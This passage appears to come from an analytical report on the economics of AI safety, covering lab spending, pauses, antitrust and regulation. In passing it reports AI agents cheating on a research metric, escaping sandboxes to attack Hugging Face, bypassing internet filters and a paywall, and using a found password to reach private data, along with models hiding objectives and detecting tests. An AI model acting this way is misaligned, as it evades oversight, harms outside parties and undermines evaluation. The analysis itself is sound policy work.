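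Anthropic's overall safety score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, while its valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, and its grade for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, rose from D to D+.

The index measures practices and openness, though, and includes little about how much companies spend. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that does good work in secret can score badly. Seven experts set the grades, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they took four of the bottom five places. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit a company that lets users download and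 modify its models.

Small changes in the grades also mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross a boundary. The 2026 edition used nine indicators for current harms, two more than the previous edition, so part of any change may come from the new indicators.

Even so, the index does not support the idea that safety rises automatically with wealth. None of the nine companies received an A in any area, and the best grade for existential safety was a D+. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of money from the effects of other differences, such as nationality, management and whether a company publishes its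 models' weights.

### Profits and accidents at airlines

Economists have better evidence from industries where accidents are easy to count. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines over the period 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, controlling for how much the airline flew, its experience and the kinds of routes it served. Using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect, because a crash can also cause losses.

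Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents the following year. The pattern was clearest among smaller carriers and weak or absent among the largest. Rose also found it in reports of less serious incidents, which matters because fatal crashes are so rare. If financial trouble raises an airline's average from one accident a year to 1.2, detecting the increase from that airline's records alone might take decades, so Rose had to combine data from many airlines and years.

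Rose's study of profits that airlines had already made complements Keeley's work on banks, which concerned expected future profits. An airline short of cash can put off maintenance, keep old aircraft longer or hire less experienced pilots, even if its managers would prefer not to.

As in the bank studies, the quality of management may explain both the airlines' profits and their safety records. A regulator also set minimum safety standards for the airlines, so the results apply only to safety above that legal minimum. AI labs had no comparable minimum in 2026.

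Another reason her results may not apply to AI is that airlines already knew how to turn money into safety. They could replace a worn part or send a pilot for more training, and engineers understood what would happen if they didn't. Labs have no such established fixes for a model that might deceive its developers. A plane crash also harms the airline's own customers, while an AI disaster could mostly harm people who never bought anything from the lab.

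If the pattern carries over, the greatest risk may come from labs in financial trouble. An extra billion dollars might prevent more harm at a small lab that is cutting its testing team than at Anthropic, which has very large cash reserves. This is an inference from the weaker pattern at large airlines, and no one has tested it on AI companies.

### Can money buy safety results?

Whether richer labs do more safety work depends partly on whether they can buy research as easily as they buy chips. If only 100 people can do a certain kind of safety research and every lab doubles its budget for hiring them, the labs may employ the same 100 people at twice the pay. Higher pay should attract newcomers over several years, but that won't help a lab that needs results before its next release.

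AI could remove this bottleneck by doing the research itself. Anthropic tested this idea in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day need to train AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers simulate this by having a weak model teach a stronger one and measuring how much of its ability the stronger model still shows despite the poor teaching.

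They score the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80 percent correctly if it learned from perfect answers. If the strong model reaches 65 percent after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a score of 0.23. Anthropic then gave nine copies of Claude a place to run experiments, a shared forum for their findings and a way to check their scores. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, the copies reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

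The results were weaker outside the original task. The best method scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried a method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it instead of learning from the teacher.

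Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute for half a year would pay for roughly 20,000 projects of this size at $18,000 each, so money evidently did not limit this kind of research. The agents did well because they had a clear problem and a score they could check repeatedly. Researchers have no score they trust for many of the most serious questions, such as whether a very capable model is hiding its intentions. People also still have to choose the problems and catch the agents' cheating.

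The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus described a model's potential to detect that it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on judging its safety. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a lab could pay for twice as many tests and become more confident without learning much about how the model behaves elsewhere. Money can help make tests more realistic, but the lab first has to know which features of a test the model is detecting.

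Richer labs can buy a lot of safety work that people already know how to do, including security, monitoring and routine tests. They can also pay for many more attempts at unsolved safety problems. Nobody has measured how much risk either kind of spending removes.

### Which customers pay for safety?

A lab's safety spending may depend on who its customers are as well as how much they pay. Gertz and Kilcrease compare four markets for AI and expect the differences between them to affect which precautions labs find profitable, but they have no measurements of safety spending.

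| Use | Reasons to want safety | Reasons it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Legal duties, reputation, and security staff who watch for unusual behaviour | Buyers struggle to compare the risks of different models |
| Consumer | People want to protect their own data | Few people consider risks to society, and companies earn more when people use a product more |
| Government | Governments bear more of the cost of a catastrophe and can put safety terms in contracts | Armies and police may want a lab to remove safeguards |
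| Internal (the company uses its own models) | Fewer people have access, so strangers have less chance to misuse the models | Outsiders can't inspect the models, and the company may see less need for safeguards |

Gertz and Kilcrease are most hopeful about business customers. Most people in the industry expect these customers to bring in the most revenue, and a hospital or power company won't want to trust an AI system it can't understand. Labs might then compete to prove their models are reliable, a "race to the top" that would also benefit the public to some extent.

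But as Askell and colleagues pointed out, markets provide too little reward for safety that protects people other than the buyer and seller. In this invented example, each safeguard costs the lab 3, and a business will pay at most what the safeguard saves it.

| Safeguard | Saves the buyer | Saves other people | Will the buyer pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops an assistant deleting the buyer's files | 8 | 1 | Yes |
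| Stops a hijacked assistant attacking other companies | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Stops the same model helping someone make a pathogen | 1 | 50 | No |

A cautious customer that wants the second safeguard can protect outsiders without meaning to, because a company whose software attacks someone else faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Liability rules could give the lab a reason to build the third safeguard by making the lab or its customers pay for more of the harm.

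Business customers can also want things that make misuse harder to catch. A lab can spot more of its dangerous users if it keeps records of what people ask its models, but a law firm or a bank may insist that it keep none. thezvi lists data-retention issues with the Fable model among Anthropic's problems in the third quarter of 2026. If customers left for that reason, they made monitoring more expensive for Anthropic, whatever they thought about safety in general.

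Buyers who want to reward the safest model may be unable to tell which one it is. Labs publish model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but each lab uses its own format and writes mainly for technical readers. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a business may unwittingly buy a riskier model than it wants, or buy nothing. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't work out the risks. If insurers used to pricing unusual risks can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, an ordinary purchasing department will probably struggle too.

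The safety index gives mixed support to the hope that business customers will push labs toward safety. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and has the highest score, while OpenAI, which has relied more on consumers, comes second. But Mistral also sells to companies and governments, and it comes last. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they had any customers, so its score may reflect their beliefs more than its customers' demands.

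Business and consumer sales are also hard to separate. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. A lab that sells mainly to businesses therefore still has a reason to appeal to individuals. The prospectus also acknowledges that regular use could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that "are not yet fully understood", and that children may be especially at risk. An employer deciding whether to buy Claude for its programmers has little reason to investigate these risks.

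Governments have the broadest reasons to want safe AI, since they have to deal with a catastrophe no matter who caused it. They can use their contracts to set standards that the rest of the market adopts. But a government can also punish a lab for keeping its safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on military and law-enforcement uses, and NDTV reported that the Pentagon banned the company after disagreements about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies that once prohibited military uses had gradually reversed those policies. A lab that depended heavily on military contracts would find it harder to defend such limits.

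A lab that uses its AI internally has no outside customer to satisfy. Gertz and Kilcrease give the example of a biotech company that secretly uses its own AI to automate research and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Frontier labs also use their models to build the next ones. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August 2026, and the company said it screened every action before an agent carried it out. Its monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, which would be more than 21,000 blocked decisions that month.

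Anthropic had a reason to pay for this monitoring, because a misbehaving agent could damage its research or leak its models. But the lab decides how strict the monitors are, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a blocked decision was a serious danger or a harmless mistake. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, verify its safety practices and track measurements like these. If labs come to earn more by using their best models themselves than by selling them, these evaluators may have to supply the pressure that otherwise comes from cautious customers.

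## Can a profitable lab afford to slow down?

A profitable lab can pay its bills through a pause of several months, but it is much less sure to keep its customers or its position against rivals that don't pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks and often because their models had broken into computers they weren't supposed to access. Both companies kept selling their existing models. Anthropic has made any broader pause conditional on competitors joining, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky.

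### The price of three idle months

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted by Hindustan Times. If Anthropic left all of that capacity idle for three months, it would still pay about $9.3 billion. It could afford to, since that is about 7 percent of the cash and short-term investments it held in June. Anthropic also gave the banks running its share sale an option to buy another 147 million shares, which would bring in $12.2 billion at $83 each.

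But a lab that pauses training can keep serving customers. Suppose two thirds of the SpaceXAI capacity normally goes to training and research, and the rest to customers.

| What Anthropic does for three months | Spent on idle machines |
|---|---|
| Switches everything off | $9.3bn |
| Stops training and research but keeps serving customers | $6.2bn |
| Also moves half of the freed machines to serving customers | $3.1bn |
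| Also gives the other half to safety research | $0 |

Anthropic owes SpaceXAI $9.3 billion in every row and would owe the same if it kept training, so a pause changes only what it gets for the money. During the 2026 shortage, a pause might have saved money, because machines taken off training could have replaced some of the expensive short-term compute Anthropic was buying. If demand for compute were weak, Anthropic might find no customers for the freed machines. The last row is optimistic, because safety took only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the week it measured, and a safety team can't immediately make good use of several times its normal compute.

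For a longer pause, Anthropic could use the exit clause in the SpaceXAI contracts, which would cap the bill at about the same amount. Anthropic would then have fewer machines when it wanted to resume, and SpaceXAI, also a rival, could train its own models on the machines Anthropic gave up.

Lost sales could cost more than idle machines, though the losses would come later, as rivals released better models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026, to $81 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). If a pause set Anthropic back by one month of growth like that, and it never caught up, it would lose about $8.5 billion of gross profit a year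 at its first-half margin. Each year's loss would be nearly as much as the one-time cost of leaving its machines idle for three months.

Carrying on has costs too. Anthropic warns that it may discover what a model can do only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Suppose a three-month pause cost $20 billion, and the accident it might prevent would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion. The pause would be worth it to shareholders if it cut the chance of that accident by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Counting the harm to everyone else would lower that threshold. Nobody knows how much a three-month pause would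 reduce the risk, and it might be less than 1.3 points if the lab had no good idea what to fix.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The first pauses followed an attack by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to joint slowdowns.

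| Lab | What it stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got past internet filters during training | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
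| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Its models had entered real computer systems | Several weeks for the training environments |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | The start of training for a new frontier base model | It wanted better protection against theft | More than a month |

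OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This training comes late in development, so pausing it can delay a nearly finished product. But any delay to GPT-6 Astra was short, since OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got through to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

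Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covered, probably had the most direct commercial cost, because OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. OpenAI had told investors that it expected annualised revenue to rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. By the end of November, its revenue was about $1 billion a month below an internal target. The missing model may explain some of this gap, but OpenAI had also cut prices on its cheaper models and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, so $1 billion a month is closer to an upper limit on the revenue lost by shelving Astra than an estimate of it.

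Anthropic's first pause also followed break-ins. A mistake during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system, and opened a person's private data. Anthropic suspended certain tests and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments.

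The training run's delay is the longest of the completed delays and perhaps the easiest to explain to shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This improves safety, because a thief could remove the model's protections, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a lab that cared only about profit might have waited too. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but its accounts don't list the cost of this delay separately.

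According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were each trying to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that it lost customers. Both cut back within a few weeks of each other, so each fell less far behind competitors than it would have alone. Both also faced pressure from their own staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and some people in the industry believed the letter led directly to the pauses.

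More incidents came to light in October. The day before its prospectus became public, Anthropic said that Claude had bypassed a paywall and read voter counts from the state of Georgia without a human's permission. When thezvi, a close observer, reviewed the prospectus, he was already waiting for version 6.2 of OpenAI's Astra, so he didn't expect OpenAI's releases to stop for long.

### Anthropic's conditions for a longer pause

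Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

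Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by the blogger itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). The new policy replaces the old promise with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and a set of safeguards that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it raised $30 billion, so a shortage of cash is an unlikely explanation. Its stated worry was its position relative to competitors, which money does little to improve when rivals have money too. First place on Epoch AI's index changes hands about every seven weeks, so few labs could show a significant lead for long.

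In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI was speeding up its own development. It argued that it would be "good for the world to have the option to slow" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). Anthropic would pause only if other frontier developers verifiably did so too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The reason, according to a summary by Fudan University, is that one lab stopping alone would accomplish much less.

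How much one lab can slow the field by stopping alone depends on where the other labs get their ideas. If the leader stops for three months and its rivals do all their own research, they gain three months on it, and the frontier may pass to a less careful company. If they mostly copy the leader, they soon run out of things to copy, and the whole field slows down. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. That lag suggests that at least some developers are followers, but it doesn't show how many would keep advancing without a leader to follow. Every lab can also justify not stopping alone by telling itself that it is the careful one.

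Anthropic's second argument is that making AI safer requires more powerful AI. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* found this argument throughout the draft prospectus. If the argument is right, a pause also delays the safety research that is supposed to happen during it. It is probably right for some research, such as studying a kind of deception that weaker models can't manage. It is less convincing for problems that labs already see in their current models, such as the break-ins of 2026.

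Dario Amodei set out a fuller plan in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that he published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that "building it too fast is reckless", but also that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He proposed three steps:

1. Labs let independent evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's.
2. American labs, and others in democratic countries, coordinate on the pace of development.
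3. Governments, eventually including China's, cooperate to do the same.

The first step is the cheap one, and Anthropic committed to it alone before OpenAI matched it. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Evaluators may find reasons to slow down, but paying them doesn't by itself slow AI development.

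The later steps depend on other people. Amodei thought the best way to slow the industry was "via regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it would also cover the unwilling ones. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

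Six weeks later, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take them, TechCentral.ie reports. Caution could therefore hurt Anthropic's shareholders even if rivals' speed endangers the public, as Amodei writes in his essay. thezvi reads the prospectus as a refusal to go beyond embedded evaluators unless the whole industry does. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay the share sale. He concludes that society can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

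### Do public shareholders make a pause harder?

Public shareholders can't order Anthropic to keep training, because they don't elect most of the board and the founders can outvote them. Anthropic also warned investors that its directors' duty to consider other people may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. That warning would make it harder for a shareholder to claim that a safety pause came as a surprise.

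Shareholders can sell, though, and push the price down. If Anthropic wanted to raise another $50 billion for compute, it would have to issue about 600 million shares at $83 each, or about 830 million at $60. A low price also makes its shares less useful for paying staff. Private investors can refuse to put in more money too, but a listed company learns what investors think of a pause on the day it announces one. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at about $97, so they could fall sharply on bad news.

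At the $1.5 trillion offer valuation, a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost shareholders $15 billion, more than the cost of leaving the SpaceXAI machines idle for three months. The founders together own about 10 percent of the company, so they would lose about $1.5 billion, much of it pledged to charity, and they can afford to ignore that loss. Thousands of employees with most of their savings in Anthropic shares may care more, and a lab needs to persuade them that a pause is worthwhile.

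A stock market listing can also help safety by requiring a lab to disclose risks. Companies selling shares have to tell buyers about serious risks, so Anthropic disclosed the details of its delayed training run and how long its models had spent inside other people's systems, both of which a private lab can keep secret.

Anthropic listed those risks over about 94 pages of its prospectus, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It told investors that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also said new models might arrive too quickly to evaluate properly. In the same article, Wharton professor David Hsu said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability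 could outpace safety.

These warnings may be sincere, and Amodei has said similar things for years, but they also have commercial uses. A company that discloses a danger is better protected against lawsuits if the danger materialises. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them frightening. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* describes investors' fears of a market fall and of tougher regulation from a Democratic Congress, but Anthropic had hundreds of billions of dollars of compute to pay for and went ahead with the IPO.

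OpenAI, by contrast, chose to stay private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". There is a good safety case for waiting, since a private company can shelve a model without its share price dropping the next morning. But OpenAI also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Going public would also have meant explaining its large losses and missed revenue targets to the public in detail. OpenAI still depended on investors as a private company, because it was trying to raise billions from them that same autumn.

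We can't learn much from either decision about which company would stop if it had to. OpenAI was private and short of money when it shelved a finished model, and Anthropic was rich and preparing to go public when it delayed a training run. A better test would be whether a publicly traded lab holds back a product its shareholders expect.

### An agreement to go slower is also an agreement not to compete

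In the simple contest for a prize of 100, two equal labs each spend 25 and expect a profit of 25. If they agree to spend only 10 each, each still wins half the time, and its expected profit rises to 40. Both labs therefore gain from an agreement that slows the race, even if neither cares about safety.

The agreement also gives each lab a reason to cheat. If one lab keeps to 10 while the other secretly spends 22, the cheater wins 69 percent of the time and has an expected profit of about 47. The honest lab's expected profit falls to about 21, less than it would have earned with no agreement. So before signing, a lab would want a way to check on its rival, and embedded evaluators could help with that.

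An agreement between AI labs to slow down could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a pact as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that protects joint research covers these pacts only in part. Labs would also have to consider their duties to shareholders and the risk of private antitrust lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can usually collect three times its losses.

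Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association couldn't justify its ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The case concerned prices, and a court might be more lenient towards an agreement to finish a specific safety test before release, but an agreement simply to train more slowly looks uncomfortably similar to the engineers' ban.

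Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on pace, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the essay's proposals within hours. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that slowing the frontier would create a cartel of established labs, and that the accompanying rules would crush newcomers who can't afford to comply.

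Both labs would gain by this arithmetic, so critics have reason to suspect the motive, but whether the public would lose is still unclear. If the labs had been spending the saved money on moving unsafely fast, customers might accept a later model in exchange for a safer one. An antitrust waiver limited to safety tests and training pauses, with government officials in the room and no discussion of prices or customers, would remove some of the danger. A government rule that applied to every lab would remove more, because the labs would need no agreement with each other.

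### Two rich labs, many poor ones, or divisions of large companies

Two rich labs could each afford to stop alone for several months, but neither would want to while the other kept going. They are the most likely to keep an agreement to pause, since each has only one rival to watch and enough cash to survive the pause. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate progress at the frontier. But if both stopped and open models kept improving at their usual rate, those models would catch up in about four months. For a longer pause, other labs would have to join, unless they stopped improving once they had no leader to copy.

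If the field consisted of many poor labs, few could afford to pause alone. A lab with six months of cash that paused for three would have to raise money with three months left and nothing new to show investors. An agreement to pause would also be fragile, because a lab facing bankruptcy has little to lose by breaking it. But a poor lab can't buy a very large training run, so a lab that broke the agreement might do less harm. Poor labs might also accept a pause if a government paid their bills during it, which would cost far less than paying Anthropic's.

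A lab that is part of a large company could stop alone at the lowest cost. Google would still have its advertising income, and it could move the idle chips to search or rent them to cloud customers. Its managers might face less trouble from shareholders, judging by the rise in Alphabet's shares after Amodei called for a slowdown. But they would have to want to stop, and Google could also afford to catch up while other labs paused. Outsiders would have more trouble checking that Google had kept an agreement. Its data centres also run search, advertising and other companies' software, so a secret training run would be easier to hide there than at Anthropic, which trains and serves one family of models.

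## Which companies would safety regulators have to reach?

Regulators would mainly have to reach the companies that train the most capable models, whether or not those companies make a profit. Laws in the European Union and three American states identify developers by how much computation they use in training, and the state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue. These tests cover today's leading labs, but the state laws place lighter duties on a well-funded lab with little revenue, and none of the four laws targets a company that controls distribution but buys its model from someone else. Rules for application firms can also help, although in one theoretical model, weak rules on those firms alone could make products less safe.

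### Who can reduce a risk, and who can pay?

A regulator needs to know which company can reduce a risk, and whether that company has the money and influence to comply or resist. Profits are evidence only about money and influence. The company best placed to act depends on the risk:

| Risk | Who can do most about it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant deletes a customer's files | The application firm, which decides what the assistant may touch | The lab can train the model to ask first |
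| A user wants help making a pathogen | The lab, which can train the model to refuse and watch for repeated attempts | The application firm can block the user |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test | The lab | The cloud company can cut off the machines |
| A criminal runs an open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud company | The chip maker can stop selling to a careless cloud |

Nvidia earns more than any other company in the industry and could pay almost any fine, but it can't retrain Claude or see what users ask Claude. It could threaten to withhold chips from careless labs, but it would first have to identify them.

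Even when the law is clear and a regulator has chosen its target, a company with money and political connections may be hard to regulate. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### How four laws choose companies

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Whatever their revenue, developers of these models must test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

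California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They also have a $500 million revenue test, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Models covered | Revenue test for heavier duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
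| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500m | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500m | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500m | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois fines. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major lab in the world.

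A lab can cross the state threshold of 10^26 operations long before it has $500 million in sales. If a processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about 69 million processor-hours and costs about $140 million. Several young labs have raised far more than that from investors.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places extra duties on large developers, those that also meet the revenue test. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers must also write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single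 incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year.

The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the audit checks whether the developer met the law's requirements and followed its own plan, so a developer that writes an undemanding plan could pass easily.

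From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, and private ones must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more. OpenAI would presumably have to list Microsoft. These lists give regulators a better idea of who might be influencing a lab, but they leave out suppliers that own no shares.

### Four companies put to the test

The companies below are invented. The last two rows show the largest fine the EU could impose under its rules for general-purpose models if it found that those rules applied to the company. €15 million is converted to about $18 million.

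| | Rich independent lab | Frontier lab with few sales | Application firm | Distribution owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25, to modify an open-weight model that took 9 × 10^25 | None |
| Annual revenue | $30bn | $0.2bn | $1bn | $300bn |
| Annual operating profit | $1bn | –$3bn | $0.05bn | $90bn |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
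| State duties | All | Basic ones only | Unclear | None |
| Largest EU fine | $900m | $18m | $30m | $9bn |
| Fine as a share of operating profit | 90% | No profit | 60% | 10% |

The rich lab is covered everywhere, and would be even if it made a loss. Revenue is a better test for coverage than profit because a lab can eliminate its profit by buying more training compute. A profit test would have exempted OpenAI in 2025.

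In the three states, the lab with few sales is exempt from the audit and the written safety plan, although its model may be as capable as the rich lab's. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had not sold a product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. The lab, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, hasn't disclosed how much computation it uses.

Even Anthropic would have fallen below the revenue threshold in 2025 if these laws had been in force. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and Anthropic's 2024 revenue was about $380 million, judging by its 12-fold growth in 2025. A fast-growing lab can therefore be at the frontier for a year or more before the heavier duties apply.

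If the distribution owner bought the lab with few sales, the lab would count as large, because the law adds together the revenues of companies under common control. A minority investment wouldn't have this effect unless it brought control. The same lab could therefore have heavier duties if a rich company owned it than if that company funded it without controlling it.

The application firm is the hardest case because a court could decide either way on whether it is a frontier developer under Illinois law. The law's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run as well as later modifications, which brings the firm's model to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using that much computing power, and this firm used only a fifth of it.

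The EU's rule is more specific. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The application firm used 22 percent, so it probably wouldn't count. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Gertz and Kilcrease note that malicious users can remove an open-weight model's safety filters by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), which can take very little compute.

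None of these rules on AI models covers the company that owns the distribution channel, although that company may decide what an assistant can do on hundreds of millions of phones. Consumer protection law and the EU's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, could still apply to its products.

### Why the same percentage hurts some companies more

A fine based on revenue does the most harm to companies that keep little of their revenue. If the application firm passes 70 cents of each dollar to its suppliers, a fine of 3 percent of revenue takes 10 percent of its gross profit. A company with a 75 percent gross margin, such as Nvidia, would lose 4 percent. The fine therefore becomes harsher for application firms and labs as profits move to their suppliers, even if their behaviour and sales stay the same.

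The lab with few sales could be fined at most $18 million. That is 9 percent of its revenue, but it would matter little to a company that can lose $3 billion of its investors' money a year.

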